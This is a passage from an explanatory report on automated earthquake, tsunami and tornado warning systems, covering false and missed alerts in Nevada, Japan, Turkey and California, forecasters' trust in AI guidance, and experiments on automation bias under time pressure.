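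The USGS gave a preliminary answer in January, in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Five seismometers near the border between California and Nevada had supplied the data behind the alert:

- Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres were malfunctioning.
- One had a faulty seismometer.
- One, in a built-up area, triggered on local noise. This is common there, but the noise is rarely strong enough to matter.

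ShakeAlert's software has controls meant to stop signals like these from becoming an alert, but the USGS found them insufficient. The agency did not say which control failed. It promised to change how the software recognises and handles false triggers.

The list of stations suggests part of the explanation. Requiring several stations to agree is a good safeguard as long as they fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that each station has a one in 1,000 chance of a false trigger in a given short period. The chance of five independent false triggers together is then one in 10^15. But if a single communications fault, just as rare, produces three of the five, the false alert requires only that fault and two independent false triggers. The chance rises to one in 10^9, which is a million times more likely. This is a common-cause failure within the software's check, before any person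 is involved.

A seismologist would probably have caught the error, given a little time and the traces from neighbouring stations. A magnitude 5.9 earthquake should have shaken every working instrument in the area, so quiet stations nearby would have been strong evidence against it. Someone who saw only the five bad readings would have had much less evidence to judge by.

In a real earthquake of that size, though, S waves would travel 60 km during even a 15-second check, and Carson City would get no warning. The Bay Area would have time for a check, since S waves take about 80 seconds to travel 200 miles, but an earthquake of that size would have little effect there anyway. The people with time to wait for a check are mostly those who need the alert least. It seems better to have software compare the five readings with readings from the quiet stations around them, which takes a fraction of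 a second, or to delay only the alerts to distant phones until more stations have reported.

### Magnitude 9.9 in Japan

At about 12:38 pm on 16 October 2026 an earthquake of magnitude 6.9 struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, 160 km below the surface. At 12:40 JMA's software warned much of northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, the chain that runs from Hokkaido to Kamchatka. It predicted shaking of 7 in parts of Hokkaido and the north-east. The strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1, in Hakodate. JMA withdrew the warning at 12:48.

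The software's first estimates were plausible, at roughly magnitude 6 to 7, but a later update jumped to 9.9, above the 9.5 of the largest earthquake on record. Ayataka Ebita, who heads JMA's earthquake and tsunami monitoring section, could not explain the jump to reporters that day, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). In its first statement (気象庁, 2026), JMA said only that the software had placed the source in the Kurils and overestimated the magnitude, and that it was investigating why.

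JMA gave its full findings on 17 November. Two programming faults had combined, and each involved a safeguard that JMA had introduced to prevent this kind of error.

JMA added the first safeguard in 2020, after issuing a mistaken warning for an earthquake near the Pacific island of Torishima. It set the software to ignore any station more than 700 km from the estimated source when calculating magnitude, because estimates become unreliable when an earthquake is far from Japan's network. Jiji Press' *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* reports that JMA lost this setting when it updated its computer system in 2022, and nobody noticed for four years.

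When the waves from Kamchatka arrived, the software placed their source well east of the peninsula, about 680 km too far from Japan, as the Greek news site enikos.gr reported. It then calculated a magnitude of 9.9 by applying a formula designed for earthquakes in and around Japan to readings from stations about 1,800 km from this estimated source. With the 700 km limit in place, the software would presumably have had no usable station and could not have calculated a magnitude.

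Even then there should have been no warning, because the estimated source was outside the area that JMA's warnings cover, which ends at 154 degrees east. The second fault was that the software moved the source to the northern Kurils to predict the shaking in Japan, but kept the magnitude of 9.9 it had calculated for the more distant location. In 2023 JMA had introduced a rule that both calculations must use the same source, but according to Jiji's Japanese report on the findings, the programmers had not fully built it into the software.

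A limit on magnitude would not have prevented the warning. After the false forecast of 2016, JMA (気象庁, 2016) had announced that it would set an upper limit and discard impossibly large wave readings. According to Dnews, a Greek site citing the Japan Times, 9.9 is the highest magnitude the system can send out, so the software may have calculated an even higher one. Capping the estimate at 9.5 would still have produced a warning of catastrophic shaking. The software needed to treat an impossible magnitude as a sign of an earlier error in the calculation and discard the whole estimate.

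Four months earlier, on 8 June 2026, waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines reached Japan, and the software reported a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in Miyagi, in the north-east. The report was only a forecast, and no station in Japan recorded any shaking that people could feel. JMA said in its notice (気象庁, 2026) that it would study better ways to identify distant earthquakes. The mistake was different from October's, but in both cases the software attributed waves from outside the network to a source near Japan.

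### Trains, phones and the eight minutes

The warning stopped 14 trams in Sapporo for several minutes, and some of JR Hokkaido's trains also halted. Bullet trains between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi stopped too. Early reports blamed the alert, but the operator, JR Central, said that night that it was not the direct cause, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*. The bullet train stoppage therefore shouldn't be counted simply as an effect of the false alarm, although many accounts do so.

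Many phones did not receive the alert because a fault stopped NTT Docomo, one of Japan's main mobile operators, from sending it to its customers. Jiji Press also reported the fault that day. According to the Japanese site Keitai Watch (ケータイ Watch), Docomo said its system had misread data that differed from what it usually received. The fault spared Docomo's customers a false alarm, but they would also have missed a genuine warning sent in the same form.

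Cancelling took eight minutes, which is too slow to stop people from taking cover. If an earthquake had struck 1,000 km from Hokkaido at 12:38, the S waves would have arrived soon after 12:42. By the time the cancellation came, people in Hokkaido had been waiting several minutes for shaking that should already have started. They could still learn from it that it was safe to stop sheltering, and operators could restart their trams.

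Human approval before the warning may have been more practical here than in Nevada, because the supposed source was so far away. At 1,000 km, P waves arrive after about 143 seconds and S waves after about 250, a gap of 107 seconds. If the earthquake had been real, an official could have spent 20 seconds checking the reading and still given the nearest part of Hokkaido more than a minute of warning. Twenty seconds might well have been enough to spot the error, since the estimate had just jumped from about 7 to a magnitude never recorded anywhere.

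The objection to a human check is that a person might also reject a real giant earthquake because it looked impossible. JMA's network stops at eastern Hokkaido, so its staff would have had little evidence that the software lacked. A person on duty would also have to be ready at every hour for an alarm that might come once in a decade. If JMA wanted a human check, the most defensible version would apply only when the source is far outside the network and the magnitude is larger than any on record. The software could hold the alert for 20 seconds and then send it unless somebody objected. For an earthquake near the coast, the same pause would do far more harm than good.

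Checking the software in advance would not have delayed any alerts. If JMA's engineers had run the recorded data from the 2020 Torishima earthquake through the updated system in 2022, the old mistake should have reappeared. They had reason to be wary of updates, because in October 2016 public warnings went out without naming the place where the earthquake had happened, and JMA (気象庁, 2016) traced the omission to software it had modified three weeks earlier. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that the agency had corrected both 2026 faults by 17 November.

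### The alerts that did not come in Turkey

An automatic system can also fail by sending too weak a warning or none at all, in which case a human approver has no false alarm to stop. Google's earthquake alerts use the motion sensors in Android phones. When many phones lying still in the same area start to shake at once, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and send other phones nearby one of two levels of alert. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for light shaking, while "Take Action" sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone and gives instructions to take cover.

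Google's alert system was running in Turkey on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m. and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed about nine hours later. Together they killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and Syria. Google at first told the BBC that its alerts had performed well. In 2025 it acknowledged that it had sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts for the first earthquake, although about 10 million people were close enough to have received one up to 35 seconds before the shaking. About half a million people got the quieter notification, which could easily fail to wake someone.

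*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, Barski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) traced the failure to the software's estimate of magnitude, which was between 4.5 and 4.9 while the first earthquake was under way. That was at least 2.9 too low; the Japanese estimate was too high by almost the same amount. When the researchers replayed the earthquake through improved software, it sent "Take Action" alerts to 10 million phones and "Be Aware" alerts to 67 million. This is encouraging, but engineers had changed the software knowing what it had got wrong, so the next large earthquake will be a stronger test.

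Human approval could not have helped, because an official would presumably have approved the quiet notification, and the people who needed the loud alarm would still not have received it. Correcting the estimate would have taken much more knowledge than stopping a bad alert does. A seismologist would have had to recognise from other data that the earthquake was enormous and raise the alert within seconds, while the fault was still breaking.

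People had nine hours to intervene before the second earthquake. Google's software also underestimated that earthquake, and sent 8,158 loud "Take Action" alerts and just under 4 million quieter ones. By then it was clear that the region had suffered a disaster and that further strong earthquakes were likely. Rewriting the magnitude software in that time would have been reckless, but lowering the threshold for the loud alerts across the region might have been reasonable. Aftershocks would then have set off many more of them, and some people might have switched the alerts off.

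### How often the systems are right

JMA has the longest record. It issued 298 public warnings and 17,485 forecasts between October 2007 and March 2024, counting each earthquake once, according to its review of alerts for the year to March 2024 (気象庁). It issued 108 of the warnings in the two years to March 2012, which included the great earthquake of March 2011 and many of its aftershocks, but only six in the year to March 2015.

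Noguchi (野口), of JMA, reports 33 warnings for 2024 and an accuracy score of 78.8 per cent for predicted shaking. The score is the share of districts where the prediction came within one grade of the recorded shaking, so it counts overestimates and underestimates alike. A warning on 3 June lowered it noticeably. The software briefly located a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Toyama Bay when it was actually on the Noto peninsula. It therefore measured the P waves over too long a period, included some of the larger S waves, and estimated the magnitude at 7.4. The warning was justified on the peninsula, where people felt strong shaking, but it also covered districts from the north-east to the Osaka region, and for many of them it was a false alarm.

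JMA's score cannot be converted into a false alarm rate, because one warning can be right in one district and wrong in another. Cancellations are an even poorer guide, since counting only those would give Japan one false alarm in 19 years. JMA cancelled a public warning for the first time in October 2026, although it had greatly overestimated the shaking several times before.

ShakeAlert has a shorter record. The Congressional Research Service counted 51 public alerts up to December 2021. The false alert in Nevada was a worse kind of error than most of Japan's, since there was no earthquake at all. It is hard to estimate from one such alert how often this will happen again, particularly as the USGS is changing the software in response.

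Google's figures look the best, but they count only false alerts. Allen and colleagues counted alerts for 1,279 events up to March 2024, of which only three were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. The February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey are not among the three because they were real and the system did send alerts for them. A fair record would also include the people who felt severe shaking and got no alarm, and the alarms missed in Turkey that morning outweigh all three false alerts.

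## Tornado and tsunami warnings, which a person approves

A tornado forecaster has minutes to decide, compared with seconds for an earthquake alert, and can often use that time to get information the software doesn't have. The scientist on duty at a tsunami centre also has minutes, but at first has little information beyond the seismic readings the software has already used. Human approval is therefore worth more for tornado warnings than for tsunami warnings.

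### From radar scan to warning

A US weather radar sweeps the sky at a series of angles, and a full set takes about four to six minutes. On stormy days it usually repeats the lowest sweep every two minutes or so, because that sweep passes closest to the ground. Suppose that at 5:00 pm a low sweep shows wind blowing towards the radar right beside wind blowing away from it. The storm is rotating and may produce a tornado. (The times here are illustrative.)

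Detection software marks the spot within seconds. Forecasters have traditionally treated such software as a safety net that prompts them to look at the radar data again, according to *Development of a Human-Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*. So the forecaster compares the new image with the previous one, and checks how far up the storm the rotation extends and whether the surrounding air favours tornadoes. If the next low sweep, at 5:02, shows that the rotation has tightened, many forecasters would issue a warning.

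A spotter may confirm a tornado sooner than radar can. The radar beam climbs as it travels and the Earth curves away beneath it, so 100 km out even the lowest beam is about 1.5 km above the ground. The radar can show rotation at that height but not whether it has reached the surface. It sometimes picks up debris in the air, which is good evidence of a tornado, but by then the tornado is already doing damage. Either radar detection or a spotter's report is enough for a warning, according to *Forecasters’ Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020).

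At 5:03 the forecaster places a marker on the storm. The warning software projects the storm's path and proposes a polygon, the outline of the area to warn. The forecaster adjusts the corners, chooses how long the warning will last, records whether the evidence comes from radar or an observer, and selects the safety instructions. The software assembles the text, and the forecaster sends it at 5:04. If the tornado touches down at 5:12, the lead time is eight minutes, about the recent average. Waiting for one more radar sweep would have reduced the lead time to six minutes.

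Forecasters can't enlarge a warning polygon after issuing it. If the storm turns and leaves the polygon, or outlasts the warning, they have to issue a new warning and repeat much of the procedure.

This arrangement is closer to advice than to strict approval, because the software doesn't draft a warning for the forecaster to approve. NOAA has also tested having software prepare the draft.

### Four levels of automation

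The tests took place at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma, where working forecasters try out new tools on live storms and on replays of old ones. *Development of a Human-Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* covers four yearly rounds of tests from 2014 to 2017, with 30 forecasters. A total of 27 emergency managers also took part from 2015, using the forecasts to make simulated decisions such as when to sound sirens.

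In place of a fixed polygon, the forecasters issued what NOAA calls probabilistic hazard information. This is an outline that moves with the storm, together with a probability of severe weather that changes over time. For hail and damaging wind, software could draft the whole forecast from radar, satellite and model data, and update it about every two minutes. After the 2015 round the researchers described four ways of working with it:

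- At level 1 the forecaster does everything by hand.
- At level 2 the forecaster controls the outline, and the software can supply other parts of the forecast, such as the storm's speed.
- At level 3 the software draws and moves the outline, and the forecaster can change the rest.
- At level 4 the software produces the forecast without intervention.

Forecasters could also reject a draft. In the 2015 round, they could block a single storm outline or use a slider to hide every outline above or below a chosen probability (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016, *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance*).

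When forecasters worked at levels 2 and 3, they mostly accepted the software's tracking of the storm and made their own judgement of the danger. They changed the outline in only 10 to 20 per cent of forecasts and the speed or direction in 40 to 50 per cent, but they changed the written discussion and the probability trend in more than 80 per cent.

Forecasters' use of the software's starting probability rose from about 5 per cent in 2016 to about 30 per cent in 2017. The researchers attribute the rise to the software having begun to predict how the probability would change, whereas earlier versions had it decline in a straight line. If so, the forecasters were responding sensibly to a real improvement.

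The figures for how often forecasters used each level are harder to interpret. Forecasters made about 60 per cent of forecasts by hand in 2015, but over 80 per cent at level 3 in 2016. The underlying guidance had hardly changed, but the controls for switching between levels had; they were confusing in 2015 and still incomplete in 2016. An agency that counts how often its staff accept automated drafts may therefore be measuring its screen design more than their trust.

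The software's drafts were worst for tornadoes. In 2015 it marked so many patches of rotation that forecasters deleted them and started again, and they recommended drawing tornado outlines by hand. Drawing by hand is practical because, in about 93 per cent of cases, an office has no more than four tornado warnings in force at its busiest moment.

It is less clear whether the forecasters' changes improved the forecasts. In the 2014 round, the automated probabilities were potentially more reliable, meaning that, for example, events forecast at 30 per cent happened closer to 30 per cent of the time. They also covered less ground where nothing happened. But the human forecasts scored better on other measures of accuracy. *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* reports a preliminary finding that forecasters had trouble understanding the basis of the automated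 guidance, and that their frequent adjustments sometimes made it worse. A forecaster who doesn't know why a probability is high can't tell whether it already takes the radar image into account.

In the 2016 round, the researchers asked forecasters to choose the probability that should mark the edge of the warned area. The choices varied widely and drifted downwards during the week. A high threshold could produce odd results. In one example, a threshold of 80 per cent produced a small polygon some way ahead of the storm, which took effect only several minutes after the warning was issued. The researchers dropped the task in 2017 and warned for the whole area at risk.

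Some participants thought the threshold should be lower on days with a major outbreak. The formula for warning at once justifies this only if the tornadoes on those days are likely to be more violent, so that a timely warning prevents more harm. A higher chance of tornadoes isn't a reason to lower the threshold, because the forecast probability should already include it.

### When storms multiply

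A forecaster watching ten storms can't check everything, as they could with one. Ling, James and colleagues observed and interviewed the forecasters in the 2016 round and found that they used the automated guidance to decide where to look first. When the forecasters were busy, they concentrated on the most severe threats and left the lesser ones to the software. This seems sensible, provided that the software alerts them when a minor storm suddenly strengthens.

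In the same round, James and colleagues had nine forecasters, with an average of 14 years' experience issuing warnings, rate their workload in each session on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average score was a little under 50, about typical for published studies that use the scale. The forecasters said they could comfortably manage four or five outlines at once.

| Average workload score | Thunderstorm hail and wind (drafts by software) | Tornado (by hand) |
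|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 44 | 58 |
| Large storms with tornadoes, Oklahoma | 39.2 | 72.1 |
| Merging storms with tornadoes, Alabama | 44.8 | 62.2 |
| Scattered short-lived storms, Georgia | 48.1 | 39.8 |

Only the tornado work had no automation, but its danger and fine detail probably account for more of the difference in effort in the first row than the missing software does. In Georgia (the last row), where tornadoes were not much of a threat, drawing them by hand was the lighter job. The scores also varied a great deal among the nine forecasters, so even the larger gaps are uncertain.

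The software sometimes created extra work for forecasters. When two storms merged, it could remove an outline that a forecaster had edited, along with the attached notes, and at first it did this without notifying the forecaster. During the round, the researchers added a blue outline showing a proposed merger or split, which the forecaster could accept or block.

In 2016, forecasters who overrode part of an automated outline couldn't return that part to automated control, and had to maintain it for as long as the outline lasted. This made them reluctant to intervene. If each correction adds several minutes of work, people will make fewer corrections, even when they are needed. The researchers added a way to return control in 2017.

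Tornado updates took about five minutes each, compared with under three for hail and wind. That would use up most of a typical lead time, but forecasters spent much of it on steps that an ordinary warning doesn't require, such as drawing the probability trend, which alone took more than 70 seconds. Several of the fastest forecasters in the wider experiment set the area and issued the forecast before writing the explanation. This works well because it delays only the explanation, which the public can wait for, though all six emergency managers who took part in 2017 rated it ten out of ten for importance, above the probability itself.

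### Forecasting with and without machine learning

*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct comparison, run over five weeks in May and June 2022. Two groups forecast the same storms. Both had the full output of Warn-on-Forecast, NOAA's experimental short-range storm model, and one also had probabilities that machine-learning software calculated from it. Each group included two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, mostly researchers and developers. The organisers assigned people at random and moved them between groups during the week.

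The forecasters with the machine-learning guidance scored 20 to 25 per cent higher than those without it for hail and wind, and more than 50 per cent higher for tornadoes, on a measure that rewards catching events and penalises false alarms. The tornado figure is uncertain because the forecast periods contained only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 for wind. Participants who graded the previous day's forecasts also preferred those made with the guidance.

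The guidance led forecasters to mark a larger area on one day and a smaller one on another, so it didn't simply make them more cautious. On 3 May, forecasters without it badly underestimated a wind event. Those with it marked an area almost ten times as large, including a part of Ohio where the storm model showed only a weak signal. On 26 May, the group without it marked too large an area, six times the size of the one marked by the group with it, and one forecaster with the guidance closely identified the threatened area.

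Both groups were about equally confident, even though the group with the guidance forecast better. That group also reported looking at more charts, so it gained accuracy without saving effort. The control group was only trusted not to look at the guidance, which was on the same web page. If any of them did look, the real benefit is larger than the measured one.

Two features of the trial limit what it can show about warnings. The forecasts were one-hour outlooks, and participants had an hour to draw a first version and another hour to revise it, so nobody had to decide within two minutes whether to send an alarm. The guidance also came from the same storm model that everyone was already using, so the machine learning extracted more from the existing evidence but didn't add an independent source. When the group with the guidance did poorly, the other group did too, as one would expect if the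 shared model was wrong.

Jim Kurdzo of MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped train a model on radar images of storms that produced tornadoes and similar storms that didn't. He told the reporter Oliver Morrison that it could identify likely tornadoes 15 minutes ahead better than traditional models, but that meteorologists still do better than any single model. He thinks the model would help most when a forecaster following several dangerous storms overlooks a less obvious one.

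### How forecasters come to trust a model

The forecasters whom Ling and colleagues studied treated the guidance as confirmation when it matched their own analysis, and tended to trust their analysis when it didn't. They relied on the guidance more for lightning, where they had little experience. They worried that junior colleagues might rely on it too much for everything.

If forecasters accept the software's assessment only when it agrees with their own, it can make them more confident but can't correct their mistakes. However, an experienced forecaster who has just studied the radar often has good reason to doubt the software. To judge whether to rely on it, the forecaster needs to know how often it is right in that kind of situation.

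For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022, each for about an hour and a half. Each forecaster examined one of two new AI products, which predicted either large hail or storm type up to 36 hours ahead, and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The interviewers then gave them details such as how the developers had trained the model and how often it had been right, and asked for a second rating.

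The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The second ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, with most at 7 or above. Figures on past accuracy raised the trust of 14 of the 16 forecasters, and all nine who could explore the storm-type forecasts interactively found this helpful. Whether the interviewers called the product "AI" or "new guidance" made no meaningful difference.

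But forecasters who gave a high rating weren't always ready to use the product. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but they still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Others described testing a model over many events, learning where it goes wrong and mentally correcting for that. They also complained that they already had too much to look at.

Forecasters learn a lot from personal experience about common weather, but little about tornadoes in places that seldom have them. If a model gives a 4 per cent chance of a tornado and its probabilities are accurate, on average only one such forecast in 25 will precede a tornado. A forecaster who watches the first ten has about a two in three chance of seeing no tornado, and could easily conclude that the model is useless. The model's record across the whole country would be much better evidence than anything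 one office could gather in a few seasons.

### The tornado forecast that Pittsburgh dismissed

The Weather Service's Pittsburgh office faced this problem in May 2024. Morrison reports the account of Matthew Kramar, the office's science and operations officer. An AI model called Nadocast gave a 3 to 5 per cent chance of tornadoes south-west of the city in two days' time. Kramar said this was hundreds of times the usual chance, and it seemed to be rising as the day approached. He and his colleagues saw nothing worrying in the weather data and thought the forecast had "got to be out to lunch". There were three tornadoes on 11 May and six on 17 May, the latter after another forecast of a small chance.

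Kramar now thinks the office should probably have issued some kind of alert on the 17th. The decision not to is a fair example of under-reliance, because the staff dismissed the forecast when they could have treated it as a reason to prepare. Their own analysis was useful, but they had no good evidence that it could identify this kind of day better than the model could.

Two tornado days still don't prove the model right. A 4 per cent forecast gives a 96 per cent chance of no tornado, and the account leaves out any occasions when the model gave similar odds and no tornado followed. The two days also don't show that Pittsburgh should have alerted the public two days ahead. By the threshold formula, acting at 4 per cent is worthwhile only if the benefit when a tornado occurs is more than 24 times the harm from a false alarm. Closing schools would be hard to justify on those terms, but putting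 an extra forecaster on the evening shift or telling emergency managers to watch the radar would be much easier.

Kramar now completes his own analysis before looking at the AI forecast, and if the two disagree, he asks himself why. The order matters because a forecaster who sees the AI map first may interpret the weather data to fit it. When similar conditions returned on 29 April of a later year, Kramar said, the staff understood the models better and were prepared.

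Forecasters elsewhere in the United States also use such models as advice. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (2025) reports that the storm probabilities from the testbed have helped forecasters in real operations follow trends and gain confidence. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 added Google DeepMind's to some of the blended forecasts that guide its predictions of a storm's track and strength. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, said that individual models' predictions can change wildly from one run to the next. Specialists decide which to believe, partly by comparing them with satellite images and measurements from aircraft inside the storm. They have days to decide, so they can collect evidence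 that the model lacks.

### Too low a magnitude on 11 March 2011

In the first few minutes after an earthquake, tsunami scientists have no gauge readings and nobody to call, so they base the first warning on seismic data alone.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) aims to issue a tsunami warning in about three minutes. It has simulated tsunamis in advance for earthquakes of many sizes and locations. Once staff have a location and a magnitude, software finds the matching simulations and gives an expected wave height for each stretch of coast. If the magnitude is wrong, the expected heights will be wrong too.

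On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-east Japan at 2:46 pm. JMA's first estimate was 7.9, or about a forty-fifth of the energy. The method was quick but unsuited to giant earthquakes, because it used the height of seismic waves with periods of up to about ten seconds. A longer fault produces such waves for longer, but beyond about magnitude 8 they hardly get any higher, so the estimate levels off, an effect seismologists call saturation. The fault also took around three minutes to break, so the earthquake was barely over when JMA had to publish.

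JMA had a second method, moment magnitude, which uses much slower waves and doesn't level off. It normally took about 15 minutes. This time the shaking exceeded the range of most of the suitable instruments in Japan, so JMA needed data from abroad. It had no usable figure until nearly an hour after the earthquake.

JMA quickly and correctly put all three prefectures under its highest grade of warning, and at 2:50 pm it forecast waves of 6 metres in Miyagi and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. But parts of the Iwate coast had sea walls far higher than 3 metres, and some people who heard the forecast thought they were safe. At 3:14, after offshore buoys had shown the sea rising, JMA raised the forecasts to at least 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for the other two. At about 3:30 it raised the forecasts for Iwate and Fukushima to at least 10 metres. By then large waves were already reaching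 Iwate, and power cuts had kept many people from hearing the updates.

Human approval did not correct the low magnitude, because the staff had the same saturated readings as the software. The 2011 figure of 7.9 also looked reasonable, since it was close to the size of earthquake that Japanese seismologists expected off Miyagi, whereas the false magnitude of 9.9 in October 2026 was absurd enough for a person to notice. The length of the shaking and the huge area it covered were clues that the earthquake was bigger, but JMA had no procedure for using them to improve the wave forecast within three minutes. Buoy data improved the warning almost half an hour after the earthquake.

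JMA changed its procedure in March 2013. Staff now check for signs that a calculated magnitude may be too low, such as an unusually wide area of strong shaking or unusually large slow seismic waves. If they find any, they assume the largest earthquake thought possible in that area instead of using the calculated figure. The first warning then describes the expected waves as "huge" or "high", and JMA gives heights in metres once it has a reliable magnitude. JMA also installed seismometers that can measure very strong shaking without going off scale, and added offshore instruments.

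In 2011, early reports of tsunami waves well under a metre may have reassured people before the larger waves arrived. JMA now withholds the measurement when the first waves are much smaller than forecast, and announces only that it is observing a tsunami.

The new rule will sometimes overstate the danger, but on a coast with half an hour to evacuate, that is probably better than understating it. The rule also makes better use of human judgement, because JMA decided what to assume about a doubtful magnitude when it had time to think. The person on duty doesn't have to guess how wrong the reading might be.

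### The California warning that lasted an hour

A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California at 10:44 am on 5 December 2024. About five minutes later, the US National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska issued a warning for the coast from near Santa Cruz to southern Oregon, where several million people live. Berkeley told people to leave low-lying areas, and the Bay Area's rail operator stopped trains through its tunnel under the bay. The centre cancelled the warning at 11:54 am, after sea-level readings had shown no dangerous wave.

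The two sides of the fault had mostly slid past each other sideways, which displaces little water. Scientists can't be sure of the direction of movement in the first five minutes, and they couldn't infer it from the location, because Cape Mendocino lies where sideways-moving faults meet the Cascadia subduction zone, whose fault can lift the sea floor. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake there in 1992 lifted the sea floor and sent a small tsunami along the coast. A scientist who held back the 2024 warning because the fault was probably a sideways-moving one would have risked leaving the nearest towns unwarned of a tsunami.

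The first message resulted more from a rule than from judgement. The centre initially estimated the magnitude at 7.3, and its criteria call for a warning on that coast from about 7.1. Under the same rule, the final figure of 7.0 would probably not have led to a warning. A five-minute estimate can easily be wrong by 0.3, and the person approving the message had little means of reducing that error. The staff's judgement contributed more an hour later, when they could compare the forecast with observations of the sea.

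For the towns closest to the earthquake, warning first and checking afterwards was the only safe order. San Francisco had more time, as the centre didn't expect the first wave there until about 12:10 pm. The centre could have started with a lower-level message telling San Francisco to prepare, and upgraded it if gauges nearer the earthquake detected a wave. That would have spared many people a false alarm, but in a real tsunami it would have left perhaps half an hour less to evacuate a crowded shoreline. The choice therefore depends on how quickly the city can clear its waterfront.

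## How people use automated advice when time is short

An official who approves a warning has to judge the software as well as the hazard, sometimes in less than a minute. Psychologists study this kind of judgement with simpler tasks, such as matching faces, screening luggage and identifying aircraft. In most of these tasks, they know the right answers and can make the software give wrong ones. Having less time usually makes people's own judgement worse. Its effect on how often they follow the software's mistakes seems to depend largely on whether they can form their own view in the time available.

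### How to measure automation bias

The two errors of automation bias, acting on a wrong alert and missing what the software did not flag, need different tests.

To measure the first, researchers usually ask for a person's own answer, show the software's advice and then ask again. Suppose an official does this with 200 readings, each either a real event or a false alarm. The software is right about 160 of them and wrong about 40. The official's first answer agrees with the software on 130 readings. The table shows the other 70, where they disagree.

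| | Official switches to the software's answer | Official keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (40) | 15 (correct use) | 25 (under-reliance) |
| Software wrong (30) | 9 (automation bias) | 21 (correct rejection) |

The official switches from a right answer to a wrong one nine times. That is 30 per cent of the occasions when this could have happened, but only 4.5 per cent of all 200 readings. Published papers use both kinds of figure, so a rate may be low only because its denominator is large.

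With the software's help, the official's score rises from 150 right answers to 156. The software alone would score 160. By keeping the first answer, the official avoids 21 of the software's mistakes but leaves 25 of their own uncorrected.

To measure the second error, researchers need real events that the software fails to flag. They compare how often people miss these events with and without the software. If people miss 10 per cent without it and 25 per cent with it, the software's silence accounts for 15 percentage points. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compared aided and unaided work in a task where people looked for aircraft on course to collide. People using the software were more accurate than unaided people when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Many experiments measure only the first error, although the second can cause a warning service to miss an event.

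Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation and later in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises the clinical work. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians dropped a correct answer in favour of wrong computer advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. A later analysis found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect clinical decision by 26 per cent. Most of these studies involved yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and they did not examine how circumstances such as time pressure affected the bias.

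### Experiments with a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. Both times, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

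For numerical estimates like these, researchers can calculate how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. On a closely related measure, the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a modest increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

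Moving only halfway towards automated advice can still reverse a decision. One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If the true figure is 22 per cent, the expert would correctly reject the sample based on the first estimate of 20 but wrongly accept it based on the compromise of 30. A tsunami scientist using a magnitude threshold of 7.1 could make the same mistake by averaging two estimates.

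Experts went from right to wrong in this way in 38 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI, or about 7 per cent, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The 560 include estimates that were wrong to begin with, so the rate among those that started out right was higher than 7 per cent. In the 38 cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

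The AI cut the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the AI, they were right to do so 29 times and wrong 38 times. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates vary from day to day and no group repeated the task without the AI. The 2026 paper is a further analysis of data the researchers first reported in 2025, so the two papers count as one experiment.

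People's greater reliance on software under time pressure was easier to justify in a face-matching experiment, where the software was usually right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered after the faces had disappeared, saw the verdict of simulated facial-recognition software, and answered again. They knew that the software was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Overall, its advice raised accuracy at all three viewing times, and most at the shorter ones, but wrong advice lowered accuracy at all three.

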